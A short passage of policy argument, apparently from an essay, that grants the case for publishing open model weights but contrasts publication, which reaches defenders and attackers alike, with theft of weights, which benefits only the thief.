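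Stimson argues that outsiders can inspect open models, adapt them to local needs and run them privately, and that closed models concentrate power in a few companies. These are serious reasons to publish weights, but they don't justify letting someone steal them. When a developer publishes a model, every defender can download it on the same day as the attackers. A theft gives the model only to the thief, and defenders may not know it happened.
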